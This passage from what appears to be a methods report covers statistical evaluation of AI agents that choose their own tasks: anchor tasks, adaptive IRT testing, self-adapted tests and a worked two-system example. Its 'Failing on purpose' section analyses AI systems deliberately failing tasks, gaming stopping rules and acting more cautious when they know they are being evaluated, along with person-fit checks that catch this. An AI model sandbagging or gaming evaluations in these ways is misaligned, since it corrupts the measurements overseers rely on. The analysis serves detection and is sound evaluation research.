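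This reduced the typical error in difficulty from 0.24 to 0.17 in the simulation with the strongest foresight, where candidates were 30 times as likely to pick a question they would get right. Both error figures include another correction. The model still placed all difficulties too low by about the same amount, so the researchers used two compulsory questions to move the whole scale back. They suggest that questions of known difficulty would also work. Each test simulated 1,000 candidates, and few AI evaluations have that many systems. Popular problems are also not always easy, since fame attracts attempts too.

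A more radical idea is to score only the choice. In *Choosing*, Thissen and Wainer (1992) found that the questions candidates chose could measure proficiency as reliably as the marked test. This would take very little work, because nobody would have to answer anything. But the method would be unlikely to stay valid in an evaluation that developers care about, because once they knew which choices strong systems make, they could train weak systems to make the same ones.

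### Anchor tasks and a sample of the tasks passed over

An evaluator who can collect new results does not need a theory of how systems choose, and can rely mainly on adding two kinds of results to the self-chosen record. Results on *anchor tasks*, which every system must attempt, put the systems' scores on one scale. Results on a random sample of the tasks a system passed over show how it performs on tasks it did not choose. The procedure has five steps.

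1. The evaluator fixes the menu of tasks and calibrates the anchor tasks on a reference panel that has attempted all of them.
2. Each system states its choice before starting work. Thissen and Wainer recommend recording choices in advance for exams, and here it stops a system from trying ten tasks and then declaring the one that worked.
3. The system does its chosen tasks and the anchor tasks.
4. The evaluator draws tasks at random from those the system passed over, and the system attempts these too, with the same time, tools and budget.
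5. The evaluator estimates how the system would have done on the whole menu, and reports this alongside its result on the chosen tasks.

Suppose a menu has 50 tasks of difficulty 0. A system chooses ten and solves eight. The evaluator draws 20 of the other 40, and the system solves nine, or 45%. Since each sampled task represents two that the system did not choose, the estimated total is 8 + 2 × 9 = 26 tasks, or 52% of the menu, with a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Using only the chosen tasks, the evaluator would have estimated a success rate of 80% and an ability of 1.39 logits, compared with 0.08 logits for the whole menu. The choice effect is therefore 28 percentage points, or about 1.3 logits. If the tasks differ in difficulty, the evaluator can fit a Rasch model in which each sampled result counts twice.

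This works even if the system had perfect foresight, because the evaluator drew the sample. However, the system must try as hard on the tasks it did not choose as on those it did, like Wainer and Thissen's fully motivated candidates. Counting the sampled results towards the score gives developers a reason to ensure this.

The anchor tasks are necessary because two systems may have had different menus, and a 52% success rate on one menu may reflect more ability than 60% on another. For a system with about an even chance of success on each anchor, the standard error of its ability estimate is 2 divided by the square root of the number of anchors, or 0.5 logits with 16 anchors and 0.2 with 100. Sixteen anchors would often be enough to detect the 1.10-logit inflation in the two-task example, but not to distinguish two systems half a logit apart.

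When systems invent their own tasks, the evaluator has no menu to sample from, but can have each system attempt the tasks that the others set for themselves. With A and B from the first section, A would average 84% over both systems' tasks and B 69%, so the more capable system again scores higher. Each system may still have an advantage on the tasks it picked, and these advantages cancel only if both choose equally well. Anchors that neither system picked avoid this problem.

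The extra tasks are expensive, and the evaluator may be able to run only a few when each is a research project that takes days. Users who let the system choose its own work can still rely on the 80% figure, and the gap between 80% and 52% measures how much choosing its own tasks raises the system's score.

### A shared-task check on coding agents

Evaluations that give every system the same tasks can have a similar problem if they analyse only the successes. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) scores the process coding agents follow as well as whether their repairs pass the tests. It compares each run with other successful runs on the same task and checks whether the agent explored, edited and tested in a sensible order. The data cover 1,815 runs by eight models on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Among the runs that passed, 10.7% used poor methods, such as repeated blind retries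 or untested edits.

The main ranking uses the average quality of each model's successful runs, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4o had the lowest pass rate of the eight models but ranked third by quality. It may work neatly, or it may have solved only the easy tasks, on which neat work is easier. GPT-4o did not choose its tasks, but the statistical problem is the same as if it had, because whether a run enters the average depends on its result.

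As a check, Sahoo and colleagues ranked the models again on the 22 tasks that all eight had solved at least once, and the order was the same. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Pass rate | Quality of successful runs, all tasks | Quality of successful runs, 22 shared tasks | Quality of all runs, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 67.4 | 68.0 | 66.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 66.2 | 67.7 | 64.9 |
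| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 63.4 | 63.8 | 52.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 56.7 | 58.4 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 54.7 | 55.5 | 46.6 |

The check rules out that GPT-4o ranks third only because the other models' averages include hard tasks it never solved. All eight models score slightly higher on the shared tasks, and GPT-4o gains the least, as we would expect if its successes were already concentrated there. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrinks from 6.7 points to 5.4, so task selection seems to explain only a small part of the lead.

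But a model counts as having solved a shared task even if it passed only once in many runs, so one model's average may come mostly from the easiest of the 22 tasks while another's covers them evenly. The check still leaves out failed runs. When Sahoo and colleagues included them, GPT-4o fell to fourth, just behind Claude Opus 4.6. But that measure gives ten points for passing, and without those points GPT-4o stays third, at 49.3 to 45.8.

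Sahoo and colleagues also report that a task's failure rate had no correlation with the average quality of its successful runs. Each model might still work less neatly on harder tasks without lowering the average, because successful runs on those tasks come mostly from models that pass often, and the two models with the highest pass rates also have the highest quality scores.

The comparison would be stricter if it gave each of the 22 tasks equal weight and counted every run on them, but it would still cover only tasks that the weakest model can sometimes solve. On each of the other 25 tasks, at least one model has no successful run to score, so the evaluator can compare all eight models only by judging failures too.

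## Let the evaluator set the next task

Sampling the tasks a system passed over corrects for its choices after it has made them. *Adaptive testing* removes the choice, because the evaluator picks each next task based on the system's results so far. The tasks get harder when the system does well and easier when it does badly. This method requires a bank of tasks whose difficulties the evaluator has calibrated on a reference panel.

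### The loop

1. The evaluator starts with a rough estimate of the system's ability, usually the panel's average.
2. The evaluator picks the unused task that is most informative at that estimate.
3. The system does the task, and the evaluator scores it.
4. The evaluator estimates ability again from all the results so far.
5. The evaluator repeats steps 2 to 4 until the standard error falls below a chosen level or the budget runs out.

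*Fisher information* measures how much a result on a task narrows the estimate of ability. For the Rasch model it is

information = p × (1 − p)

and for the two-parameter model it is

information = discrimination² × p × (1 − p)

The standard error of the estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all tasks.

Under the Rasch model, a task provides the most information, 0.25, when the system has an even chance of success. A task three logits too easy or too hard provides 0.05, so it takes five or six such tasks to learn as much as from one well-matched task. In the two-parameter model, a matched task with a discrimination of 2 provides information of 1, as much as four matched Rasch tasks. But if its difficulty is two units from the system's ability, it provides 0.07, less than the 0.10 from a task with a discrimination of 1 at the same distance. Highly discriminating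 tasks are therefore most useful once the ability estimate is roughly right.

Suppose an evaluator knows nothing about a new system and starts with an ability estimate of 0 and a standard error of 2. The task bank has Rasch tasks at every tenth of a logit. After each result, the evaluator updates the estimate to the most probable ability, given the results so far and a normal prior based on the starting values.

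| Task | Difficulty | Result | New estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | Success | 1.04 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.0 | Success | 1.80 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 1.8 | Failure | 1.23 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1.2 | Success | 1.67 | 0.96 |

After the first task, the standard error is 1 / √(0.25 + 0.193) = 1.50, where 0.25 comes from the starting assumption and 0.193 from the task. Four tasks halve the uncertainty, but the 95% interval still extends almost two logits on either side of the estimate. If later tasks are well matched and add 0.25 each, the evaluator needs about 16 tasks in all for a standard error of 0.5 and about 44 for 0.3. Ge and colleagues instead predict the starting ability from an agent's language model and its scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and prompts.

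The evaluator chooses each task using only observed results, so the choice of tasks meets the conditions in the previous section for a standard IRT analysis. Strong and weak systems alike end up solving about half their tasks, so the evaluator has to compare their estimated abilities rather than their success rates.

### Adaptive tests of language models

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used a two-parameter model to follow six language models through their training. They calibrated six benchmarks on 102 other models, then tested each of the six at 61 to 94 stages of training. They judged quality partly by how close a model's rank on one benchmark was to its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the adaptive method did better on this measure than random sampling with fifty times as many questions, and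 its scores fluctuated less from one stage to the next.

*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) applied a Rasch version to 166 runs of coding agents on the 500 software repairs of SWE-bench Verified. Each test used task difficulties fitted to other runs. Ability estimates from ten adaptively chosen tasks correlated at 0.94 with estimates from all 500, and 25 tasks raised the correlation to 0.98.

Both studies also scored random tasks with IRT, so readers can separate the benefit of the scoring from the benefit of choosing tasks adaptively. Lower figures in the table are better.

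| Measure | Tasks | Random tasks, plain success rate | Random tasks, IRT | Adaptive tasks, IRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in rank, Hofmann and colleagues | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Distance in rank, Hofmann and colleagues | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Error in pass rate (points), Bulut | 25 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 3.2 |

In each row, more than half of the improvement came from taking difficulty into account when scoring. An evaluator who cannot run tasks one at a time can therefore get much of the benefit from a random set. Adaptive selection matters most in short tests.

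*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) covers more models than any of the other studies, with over 3,000 models and five benchmarks. A tenth of the models were held back for testing. Its method, ATLAS, stops once the standard error reaches a target, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, ATLAS used an average of 41 of the 5,600 items. Its ability estimates differed from those based on the full benchmark by 0.157 on average, on a scale where models range from about −3 to 3. With 100 random items, the average difference was 0.240.

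The target standard error in that test was 0.1, which should mean an average error of about 0.08, but the actual error was twice as large. Li and colleagues used a different estimation method for the full benchmark, which may explain part of the gap. The standard error formula also assumes that the fitted difficulties are exact and the model is right, so a test that stops on reaching its target standard error may be less precise than it appears.

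Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, calibrated eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models. Here "ability" means a tendency to give the response that the benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request. On three of the benchmarks, choosing about ten items adaptively estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than choosing ten at random, at 1% to 3% of the cost of the full benchmark. With 50 items, random selection did as well as adaptive selection or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

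Their results also show why an adaptive test should measure one thing at a time. Models that scored well on two benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on one that rewards answering harmless requests (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77). A single ability estimate covering both kinds of benchmark would mostly average out these opposite tendencies.

Choosing tasks only by how informative they are can also produce a lopsided test. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) warns that for coding agents this picks tasks that are too hard and too similar, which makes the score on the full set of tasks harder to estimate. Its remedy is to divide the tasks into difficulty bands and choose the most informative ones in each.

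### When the test taker picks the difficulty

In self-adapted testing, the test taker chooses how hard each item will be, and the computer supplies an item of that difficulty. In *Self-Adapted Testing*, Rocklin and O'Donnell (1987) randomly assigned participants to one of three tests of verbal ability. One was self-adapted, and the other two were fixed tests from the same item bank, one fairly easy and one fairly hard.

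The self-adapted test gave higher Rasch estimates of ability and reduced the effect of test anxiety, with no overall loss of precision. Most people chose harder items as they went on. Anxious people started with easier items but moved to harder ones just as quickly.

That experiment had no adaptive test for comparison. In a review with the same main title, Rocklin (1994) reports that some later studies found higher estimates from self-adapted tests than from adaptive ones, while others found no overall difference but found that anxiety had less influence on self-adapted tests. Self-adapted tests were less efficient than adaptive tests but more efficient than fixed ones. Pitkin and Vispoel (2001), in *Differences Between Self-Adapted and Computerized Adaptive Tests*, combined the available comparisons and found that estimates from self-adapted tests were 0.12 standard deviations higher and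 anxiety afterwards was 0.19 standard deviations lower.

*Effects and Underlying Mechanisms of Self-Adapted Testing* reports three experiments with undergraduates and concludes that people must actively choose the difficulty to get the full benefit. The order of the items does not explain all the benefits, and easier items alone cannot explain the higher ability estimates because the Rasch model accounts for difficulty. Reduced anxiety is a plausible explanation, but it gives people who evaluate AI systems little reason to use self-adapted testing.

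Letting a system choose only the difficulty limits its use of foresight, since it cannot pick the particular task it expects to solve. But the evaluator loses precision if the system chooses easy tasks. A system that always picks tasks it can solve 90% of the time provides 0.09 units of information per task, so the evaluator needs almost three times as many tasks to measure it as precisely as a system that picks tasks it can solve half the time.

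### Failing on purpose

In either kind of test, a system could try to raise its success rate by keeping its tasks easy. In an adaptive test it would have to fail some on purpose, whereas in a self-adapted test it could simply ask for easy ones. For tasks of equal difficulty, the Rasch estimate of ability is

ability = difficulty + ln(successes / failures)

Suppose a system of ability 2 tries its best on 20 tasks of difficulty 2 and solves ten. Its estimated ability is 2 + ln(10 / 10) = 2. If it instead fails six tasks on purpose so that the evaluator gives it tasks of difficulty −1, and solves the other 14, its success rate rises from 50% to 70%. But its estimated ability falls to −1 + ln(14 / 6) = −0.15. Failing on purpose therefore improves the system's result only if the evaluator reports the success rate.

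The risk is greater if test takers can go back and change their answers. Gershon and Bergstrom (1995), in *CAT and Test-Wiseness*, considered someone who deliberately answers all 30 items wrong to get easier ones, then corrects every answer at the end. They calculated a gain of at most 0.2 logits, and only for people of lower ability. More able people lose, because even a perfect record on very easy items is weak evidence of high ability. Anyone who forgets to correct their answers could lose eight logits or more.

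*Can Examinees Use a Review Option to Obtain Positively Biased Ability Estimates* (Vispoel, Rocklin and colleagues, 1999) tested this strategy in simulations and with real test takers. The strategy raised some estimates and lowered others, depending partly on the estimation method. Maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate for a perfect record, while a Bayesian method like the one in the worked example pulls the estimate towards the starting assumption. An AI evaluator can avoid the problem by not letting an agent revise a submission once the agent has received the next task.

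The test taker should not control when the test ends either. *Score Inflation due to Examinee Control of a Stopping Rule* describes people who, once past the minimum length, keep answering until they reach an item they expect to get wrong, then let the time run out. If all tasks are equally difficult and a system with ten successes and ten failures solves four more before quitting, its score rises by ln(14 / 10) = 0.34 logits. Counting the abandoned task as a failure still leaves a gain of ln(14 / 11) = 0.24 logits.

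Some systems may distort their results in other ways, such as by making themselves appear safer than they are. *Person-fit statistics* can reveal this by measuring how improbable a pattern of results is at the estimated ability. For example, a system of ability 2 has only a 1.8% chance of failing a task of difficulty −2, so two or three such failures alongside successes on hard tasks would be suspicious.

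Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested such a check on HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests. They told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either throughout or only in certain cases. With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models, the check caught at least 90% of the selectively cautious models, averaged over three versions of the prompt, but only 35% of those that were cautious throughout. Comparing each model's ability on a 40-item test with its earlier estimate caught 84% of the models that were cautious throughout. The two checks together caught 94% to 97% of all runs.

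These models were following a prompt, and a model trained to evade the checks could be harder to catch. If one system in 20 were cheating selectively and the person-fit check caught 90% of them, only about a third of the flagged systems would be cheating, and the rest would be false alarms. So a flag is a reason to retest a system, possibly on fresh tasks, before drawing conclusions.

Adaptive tests make person-fit checks harder because the system is about equally likely to pass or fail most tasks, so neither result is surprising. The evaluator can add a few tasks well below the system's estimated ability. Unexpected failures on these, or a run of early failures followed by steady success on much harder tasks, would suggest deliberate failure, but could also have an innocent cause, such as a broken tool. *A Robust Parameter Estimation Method for Addressing Aberrant Responses* points out that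 early mistakes can lead to a series of badly matched items, so the evaluator should read the logs in either case.

### A ladder of variants

Adaptive testing normally uses separate questions. For open-ended work, an evaluator could instead write one brief in several versions, each adding a constraint to the previous one. The versions below are an invented example for a data analysis task.

| Rung | What the system must do | Difficulty |
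|---|---|---|
| 1 | Estimate how a cut in bus fares affected passenger numbers, using clean data | −1.5 |
| 2 | Also allow for missing records from the busiest routes | −0.5 |
| 3 | Also separate the effect from that of a new timetable introduced the same month | 0.4 |
| 4 | Also explain why a second dataset gives a different answer | 1.4 |
| 5 | Also predict the effect in another city to within a stated margin | 2.3 |

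Wright and Douglas proposed a similar paper test in *Best Test Design and Self-Tailored Testing*. The test taker gets a booklet of items in order of difficulty and decides where to start and stop. The examiner can then look up an ability estimate in a table, using the easiest and hardest items reached and the number answered correctly. On the ladder, the evaluator decides where to start and stop.

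Suppose the evaluator again starts from an ability of 0 with a standard error of 2, and sets rung 3. If the system meets the standard, its estimated ability rises to 1.2, and the nearest rung is 4. If it then fails at rung 4, the estimate drops to 0.6, which is closest to rung 3. The system has already done that version, so the evaluator moves to the corresponding rung of a different brief.

Using several briefs also improves the estimate, because a system that knows transport economics will do well on every rung of this ladder. Suppose a system's ability on any one brief typically differs from its general ability by 0.7 logits. With 20 well-matched tasks, the standard error of general ability is about 0.83 if all the tasks come from one brief, 0.55 if they come from five, and 0.47 if each comes from a different brief. A general comparison therefore needs several ladders, although a single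 ladder can show how far a system gets with one kind of problem.

Each rung needs new data so that the system cannot reuse its earlier answer. Each rung also needs its own calibration, because a constraint may make a task easier. For example, telling the system to use a particular statistical method may save it from choosing a bad one. Constraints on the result are safer than constraints on the method, and they leave the system more of the decisions that make the task open-ended.

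A system assigned rung 4 may deliver the analysis for rung 2 without saying so. The evaluator should record this as a failure on rung 4. A figure-skating panel would credit the easier element, but recording a success on rung 2 would let the system choose its own difficulty again.

*SecProbe* (2026) comes close to a generated ladder. It tests coding agents in rounds on how well they handle security vulnerabilities. After each round, it works out the difficulty and discrimination the next tasks need to separate agents of similar ability, then selects or generates tasks to match. It predicts the difficulty of new tasks from the vulnerability type, the software specification and settings that control difficulty. The general predictors of difficulty described earlier were weak, so generated tasks would still need checking against actual results.

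### Banks, grades and ageing items

The proposed ladder needs at least three things that are in short supply. One is a large bank of calibrated tasks. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) studied eight agent benchmarks with 45 to 307 tasks each, far fewer than the thousands in ordinary question sets. One of them, SciCode, had only four tasks that between 30% and 70% of agents solved, so a test that needs 44 well-matched tasks would soon run out.

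In such small banks, a fixed selection may work nearly as well. On the benchmarks with enough mid-range tasks, using only the tasks with pass rates of 30% to 70% cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and largely preserved the ranking of agents. Calibrating more tasks is expensive. At the $90,000 per research question calculated earlier, a five-rung ladder would cost $450,000.

Reliable graded scoring is also scarce. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extended adaptive testing from pass-or-fail results to scores between 0 and 1. They assume that the expected score follows the Rasch formula, and that the variance around it is

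variance = k × expected score × (1 − expected score)

A k of 1 means a score is as noisy as a pass-or-fail result, and a lower k means each score is more informative. The evaluator estimates k from past results.

They tested the method on 21 models and five tasks, including summaries and translations, by ranking four models at a time. With 2% of the full set of answers, it put about 88% of pairs in the right order, compared with 81% for randomly chosen items. On open questions graded by a language model, the figures were 82% and 71%. The method also classed half of all pairs as ties and ordered 99% of the rest correctly. The saving excludes calibration, so the method saves work overall only after about 70 model evaluations.

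A low k shows that scores are consistent, but consistent scores can still be wrong. If an AI judge always prefers a certain style, the method will count that preference as part of ability. Balkır and colleagues note that their judge came from the same family as several of the models it graded, and recommend using a judge from a different family.

Pass rates over repeated attempts avoid some of the judging problems. In simulations from *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026), calibrating on these rates needed as few as two test takers, 30 to 60 times fewer than with single pass-or-fail results. But that result assumes an error of only 0.01 in each rate. For a task with a 50% pass rate, that takes 2,500 attempts, which is feasible for short answers but hardly for research projects.

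Evaluators still have too few items that keep their difficulty as models improve. When Li and colleagues calibrated a science test on models released before May 2024 and used it on later ones, the average error was 0.126, compared with 0.084 for a random split of models. Hofmann and colleagues point out that all the items no calibration model solved get the same maximum difficulty, so evaluators cannot tell which of them are harder for a new, stronger model.

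A bank therefore needs tasks whose difficulty exceeds the ability of the best current agents. In October, 66 of the 250 software security tasks in *CWE-bench* (2026) had an estimated difficulty above the ability of the strongest of the 11 agents tested. But even a hard task becomes easy if its solution gets into training data, and an adaptive test raises that risk by reusing its most informative tasks. ATLAS reduces this reuse by choosing at random from the five most informative tasks.

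An evaluator can check for ageing by mixing fresh tasks with old ones of the same rated difficulty. If new models succeed equally often on both, the old ratings still hold. If they do much better on the old tasks, those tasks have probably leaked, and the evaluator should retire them.

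## A complete evaluation worked through with numbers

An evaluator can combine the methods of the earlier sections by testing each system twice. In a *free round* the system picks its own questions, and in an *assigned round* it answers anchor tasks that every system gets. In the example below, two systems, A and B (not the A and B of the first section), each attempt 20 tasks per round. All the questions, ratings and results are invented.

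### The brief

Each task comes with a public dataset, such as a country's road accident records. The free-round brief is:

> Choose a question about this dataset whose answer would help someone make a decision about road safety. Register the question and your definitions before you start the analysis. Write up the answer in at most 1,500 words and submit your code and logs.

In the assigned round, a question from the evaluator replaces the first sentence.

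| Choice | The system decides | The evaluator fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Which question to ask (free round only) | The dataset and the kind of decision |
| Reading | What counts as, say, a serious accident | Definitions come before the analysis |
| Amount | How many comparisons and checks to run | Required elements, eight hours and $50 |
| Style | Order, headings and charts | The word limit |

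Every paper must contain an answer with a margin of error, a check that could have overturned the answer, and a list of the analyses that the system tried and dropped. The code must reproduce every number. A paper missing any of these fails.

The brief can influence what a system chooses. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) asked a research system, The AI Scientist-v2, to pick four of 20 invented benchmarks without showing it their difficulty. When the list included the best previous score for each benchmark, 47.1% of the choices came from the easiest of five tiers, compared with 18.0% when the scores were left out. Another system, Agent Laboratory, took the first four on the list in about 80% of the runs where it made a choice. The evaluator should therefore leave out past scores and shuffle any list of options for each run.

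Small changes in wording may also matter. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes 13 development runs of an agent that picks its own research topics. In one run, 7 of the agent's 15 candidate questions concerned storage, caching and similar limits, which resembled the limits the instructions had placed on the run. After Fujimura told the agent not to take topics from those limits and suggested societal problems instead of computer science, 14 of 15 candidates were about society. Other instructions changed at the same time, so the effect of any one sentence is uncertain. Still, both systems should get the same brief, and the report should print it in full.

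Registering a question may also affect performance, so the example requires registration in both rounds. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) made agents commit to a research direction for a minimum period and reassess it at intervals. On one research question, agents rediscovered 75.8% of known findings with both requirements and 57.9% with neither.

### Difficulty, execution and the order of judging

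The evaluator first calibrates some questions on a reference panel with an ability of 0.

| Question | Panel pass rate | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| On which day of the week do most serious accidents happen? | 73% | −1 |
| Did serious accidents become rarer, allowing for changes in traffic? | 50% | 0 |
| Did a lower speed limit reduce injuries on roads picked for their bad record? | 27% | 1 |
| Would the same limit reduce injuries in towns that have not tried it? | 12% | 2 |

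The third question is hard because roads picked after a bad year tend to improve anyway. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose A's chosen questions all have difficulty −1, while B's chosen questions and the assigned questions all have difficulty 1.

Execution judges mark each paper out of 10, and a paper passes with at least 7.

| Criterion | Marks | Standard for full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Method | 4 | The analysis can answer the registered question |
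| Conclusion | 4 | Every claim follows from the results, including unfavourable ones |
| Uncertainty | 2 | The margin of error covers the main sources of doubt |

The order of judging keeps the two scores apart.

1. Difficulty raters see the registered question and the dataset, but not the paper.
2. A reader who has seen only the paper writes down the question it answers. If that differs from the registered question, the task counts as a failure.
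3. Execution judges see the registered question and the paper in a standard format, without the system's name or the difficulty rating.
4. Auditors see the logs and code once the judges have submitted their marks. A serious undisclosed problem turns a pass into a failure.

The last step is worth the effort. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah had an AI auditor look for four kinds of flaw in AI-written research, such as reporting only the best of several results. Its accuracy was 51.4% from the paper alone, about the same as guessing, and 74.0% with the logs and code. Even then, it flagged 30% of the projects that did not have the flaw, so a person should confirm each flag.

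### The results

| System | Round | Difficulty | Passed | Pass rate | Rasch ability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Free | −1 | 18 of 20 | 90% | 1.20 | 0.75 |
| B | Free | 1 | 12 of 20 | 60% | 1.41 | 0.46 |
| A | Assigned | 1 | 8 of 20 | 40% | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| B | Assigned | 1 | 12 of 20 | 60% | 1.41 | 0.46 |

A leads the free round by 30 percentage points, or 2.3 standard errors, but the Rasch estimates put B slightly ahead because B's questions were two logits harder. In the assigned round, B leads by 0.81 logits.

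The standard error of each ability estimate is

1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

where n is the number of tasks and p the pass rate. For A in the free round, this is 1 / √(20 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.75.

A's estimated ability is 0.60 logits higher on its own questions than on the assigned ones. The Rasch estimates already account for how easy its own questions were, so this gap estimates how much A gained by picking questions that suited it. The gap has a standard error of √(0.75² + 0.46²) = 0.87, and its 95% interval runs from −1.1 to 2.3. Twenty tasks per system in each round are therefore too few to establish that A has a choice effect. B's gap is zero, but its standard error is 0.65, so B could easily have a choice effect of one logit.

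B's lead in the assigned round, at 1.3 standard errors, is not established either. Since both systems answered the same 20 questions, the evaluator can also compare them on just the questions that one passed and the other failed. In the best case for B, it passed all eight that A passed and four more. If two equally good systems differed on four questions, the same system would pass all four one time in eight.

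### How many tasks it takes

The next table shows how the standard errors shrink if the pass rates stay the same.

| Tasks per cell | Error of A's choice effect (0.60) | Error of B's lead on assigned tasks (0.81) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 200 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 330 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

With 200 tasks per cell, A's gap is 2.2 standard errors from zero, but a study of that size would miss a true effect of 0.60 about 40% of the time. Detecting that effect 80% of the time takes about 330 tasks per cell, while detecting B's lead takes about 100. At the $3,000 per run that Kirgis and colleagues allowed their research agents, 330 tasks in both rounds would cost about $2 million for each system. Most evaluators of long research tasks will therefore be able to rank systems on assigned work long before they can measure a choice effect of this size.

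These figures assume that the tasks are independent. If the 20 questions come from only five datasets, a system that misunderstands one dataset may fail all four of its questions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a formula for the effective sample size:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With four questions per dataset (m = 4) and a correlation of 0.3 between results on the same dataset (ρ = 0.3), 20 tasks provide as much information as 10.5 independent tasks, and the error of A's choice effect rises from 0.87 to 1.20.

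### If the difficulty ratings are wrong

Suppose the evaluator has misrated one group of questions by half a logit.

| True difficulty | B's lead, free round | B's lead, assigned round | A's choice effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| As rated | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| A's own questions are −0.5 | −0.29 | 0.81 | 1.10 |
| A's own questions are −1.5 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| B's own questions are 0.5 | −0.29 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
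| Assigned questions are 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 1.10 |
| Assigned questions are 1.5 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.10 |

The free-round ranking reverses in two of these cases, and A's choice effect nearly disappears in two others. B's lead in the assigned round never changes, because any error in rating the shared questions affects both systems equally.

Adding tasks doesn't remove an error that all the ratings share. If the 95% interval for the distance between the two difficulty levels is half a logit either way, the standard error of A's choice effect with 200 tasks per cell rises from 0.28 to 0.38, and the gap is only 1.6 standard errors. Also assigning A some questions of difficulty −1 would help, because the evaluator could then compare chosen and assigned work at the same level.

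Two other assumptions matter as much as the ratings. If success falls off 1.3 times as steeply with difficulty as the Rasch model assumes, the same results imply no choice effect. If judges wrongly fail 5% of good papers and wrongly pass 5% of bad ones, A's true pass rate on its own questions is about 94%, not 90%. Correcting both rounds for these errors raises the choice effect to 1.29 logits and puts A ahead of B in the free round. Judging errors matter most on easy tasks, where wrongly failing a single paper changes the ability estimate a lot.

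The evaluator should report that B did better on assigned questions, that 20 tasks are too few to rank the systems, and that A's 90% applies to easy questions it chose itself.

### Real evaluations of self-chosen research

Fujimura's main experiment resembles the free round. An agent running GPT-6.1 Sol chose its own questions about societal problems in five consecutive runs, and Fujimura reports all five. Each run produced a finished paper analysing public data on subjects such as wetlands and crop diversity. Two AI reviewers from other model families gave the papers average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10. In 19 of their 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design.

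Five completions out of five are compatible with a true completion rate as low as 48%. The agent also chose its questions partly for feasibility, as Fujimura acknowledges, and four of the five papers used the same kind of satellite data. Fujimura did not include a round with assigned questions for comparison.

The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE) at the University of Zurich is much larger. Its agents write economics papers about public policies, and a language model compares papers in pairs in a tournament that also includes human-written papers from leading journals. According to Big Muddy Blog (2026), the model isn't told which papers are AI-written. In *Following the Crowd*, Zampa (2026) analysed the ratings of 981 AI papers, which averaged 1,263 points, and 41 human papers, which averaged 1,743.

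Zampa also measured how crowded each paper's topic was, using about 1.67 million economics abstracts. For AI papers, a topic one standard deviation more crowded was associated with 45 more rating points (95% interval 6.9 to 83.1), enough to win 56% of comparisons with an otherwise equal paper. For human papers, the increase was 10.8 points (−34.3 to 56.0). Zampa infers that agents probably do better work on familiar topics, because a judge who only preferred such topics should have favoured human papers on them too. This evidence is weak because there were only 41 human papers. Whether agents do better work on crowded topics or judges prefer those topics, an agent could gain points by choosing one.

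AI systems did better against people than they did in APE in a study by Serafin Grundl that assigned both the same economics tasks. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) reports that AI reviewers ranked all three AI systems above the human researchers. APE's human papers come from top journals and are a harder standard to beat, so the better result does not mean that assigned questions suit AI systems better.

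*AI-Researcher* (Tang, Xia et al., 2025) compared guided and self-directed work by a single system. In 22 tasks the system got a research idea taken from a published paper, and in six it got only background papers and data and had to find its own idea. Five AI judges compared each result with the published paper on a scale from −3 to 3. All five rated the self-directed work higher on average, by 0.24 to 0.93 points. Tang and colleagues suggest that instructions may hold the system back.

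Task selection could explain much of this. Half of the self-directed tasks were about recommender systems, compared with only 5 of the 22 guided tasks, and most of the judges also rated the guided work in that field highly. Reweighting the guided averages to the same mix of fields shrinks the advantage to between 0 and 0.69 points. Nobody rated the difficulty of the ideas the system chose. On a matched subset, the code for its own ideas scored slightly lower for correctness than the code for assigned ones (2.25 against 2.5 out of 5). *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) takes a safer approach. It reports its 70 open-ended tasks separately from its 30 tasks with a measurable target and never compares the two sets, because they differ in field and type of contribution.

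### A reporting template

The statistical items in the template below follow existing standards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) requires a measure of uncertainty and gives full credit only if the report states the number of runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* adds exact counts and a smallest detectable effect set in advance. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) has the evaluator report which sources of uncertainty they considered and which they left out.

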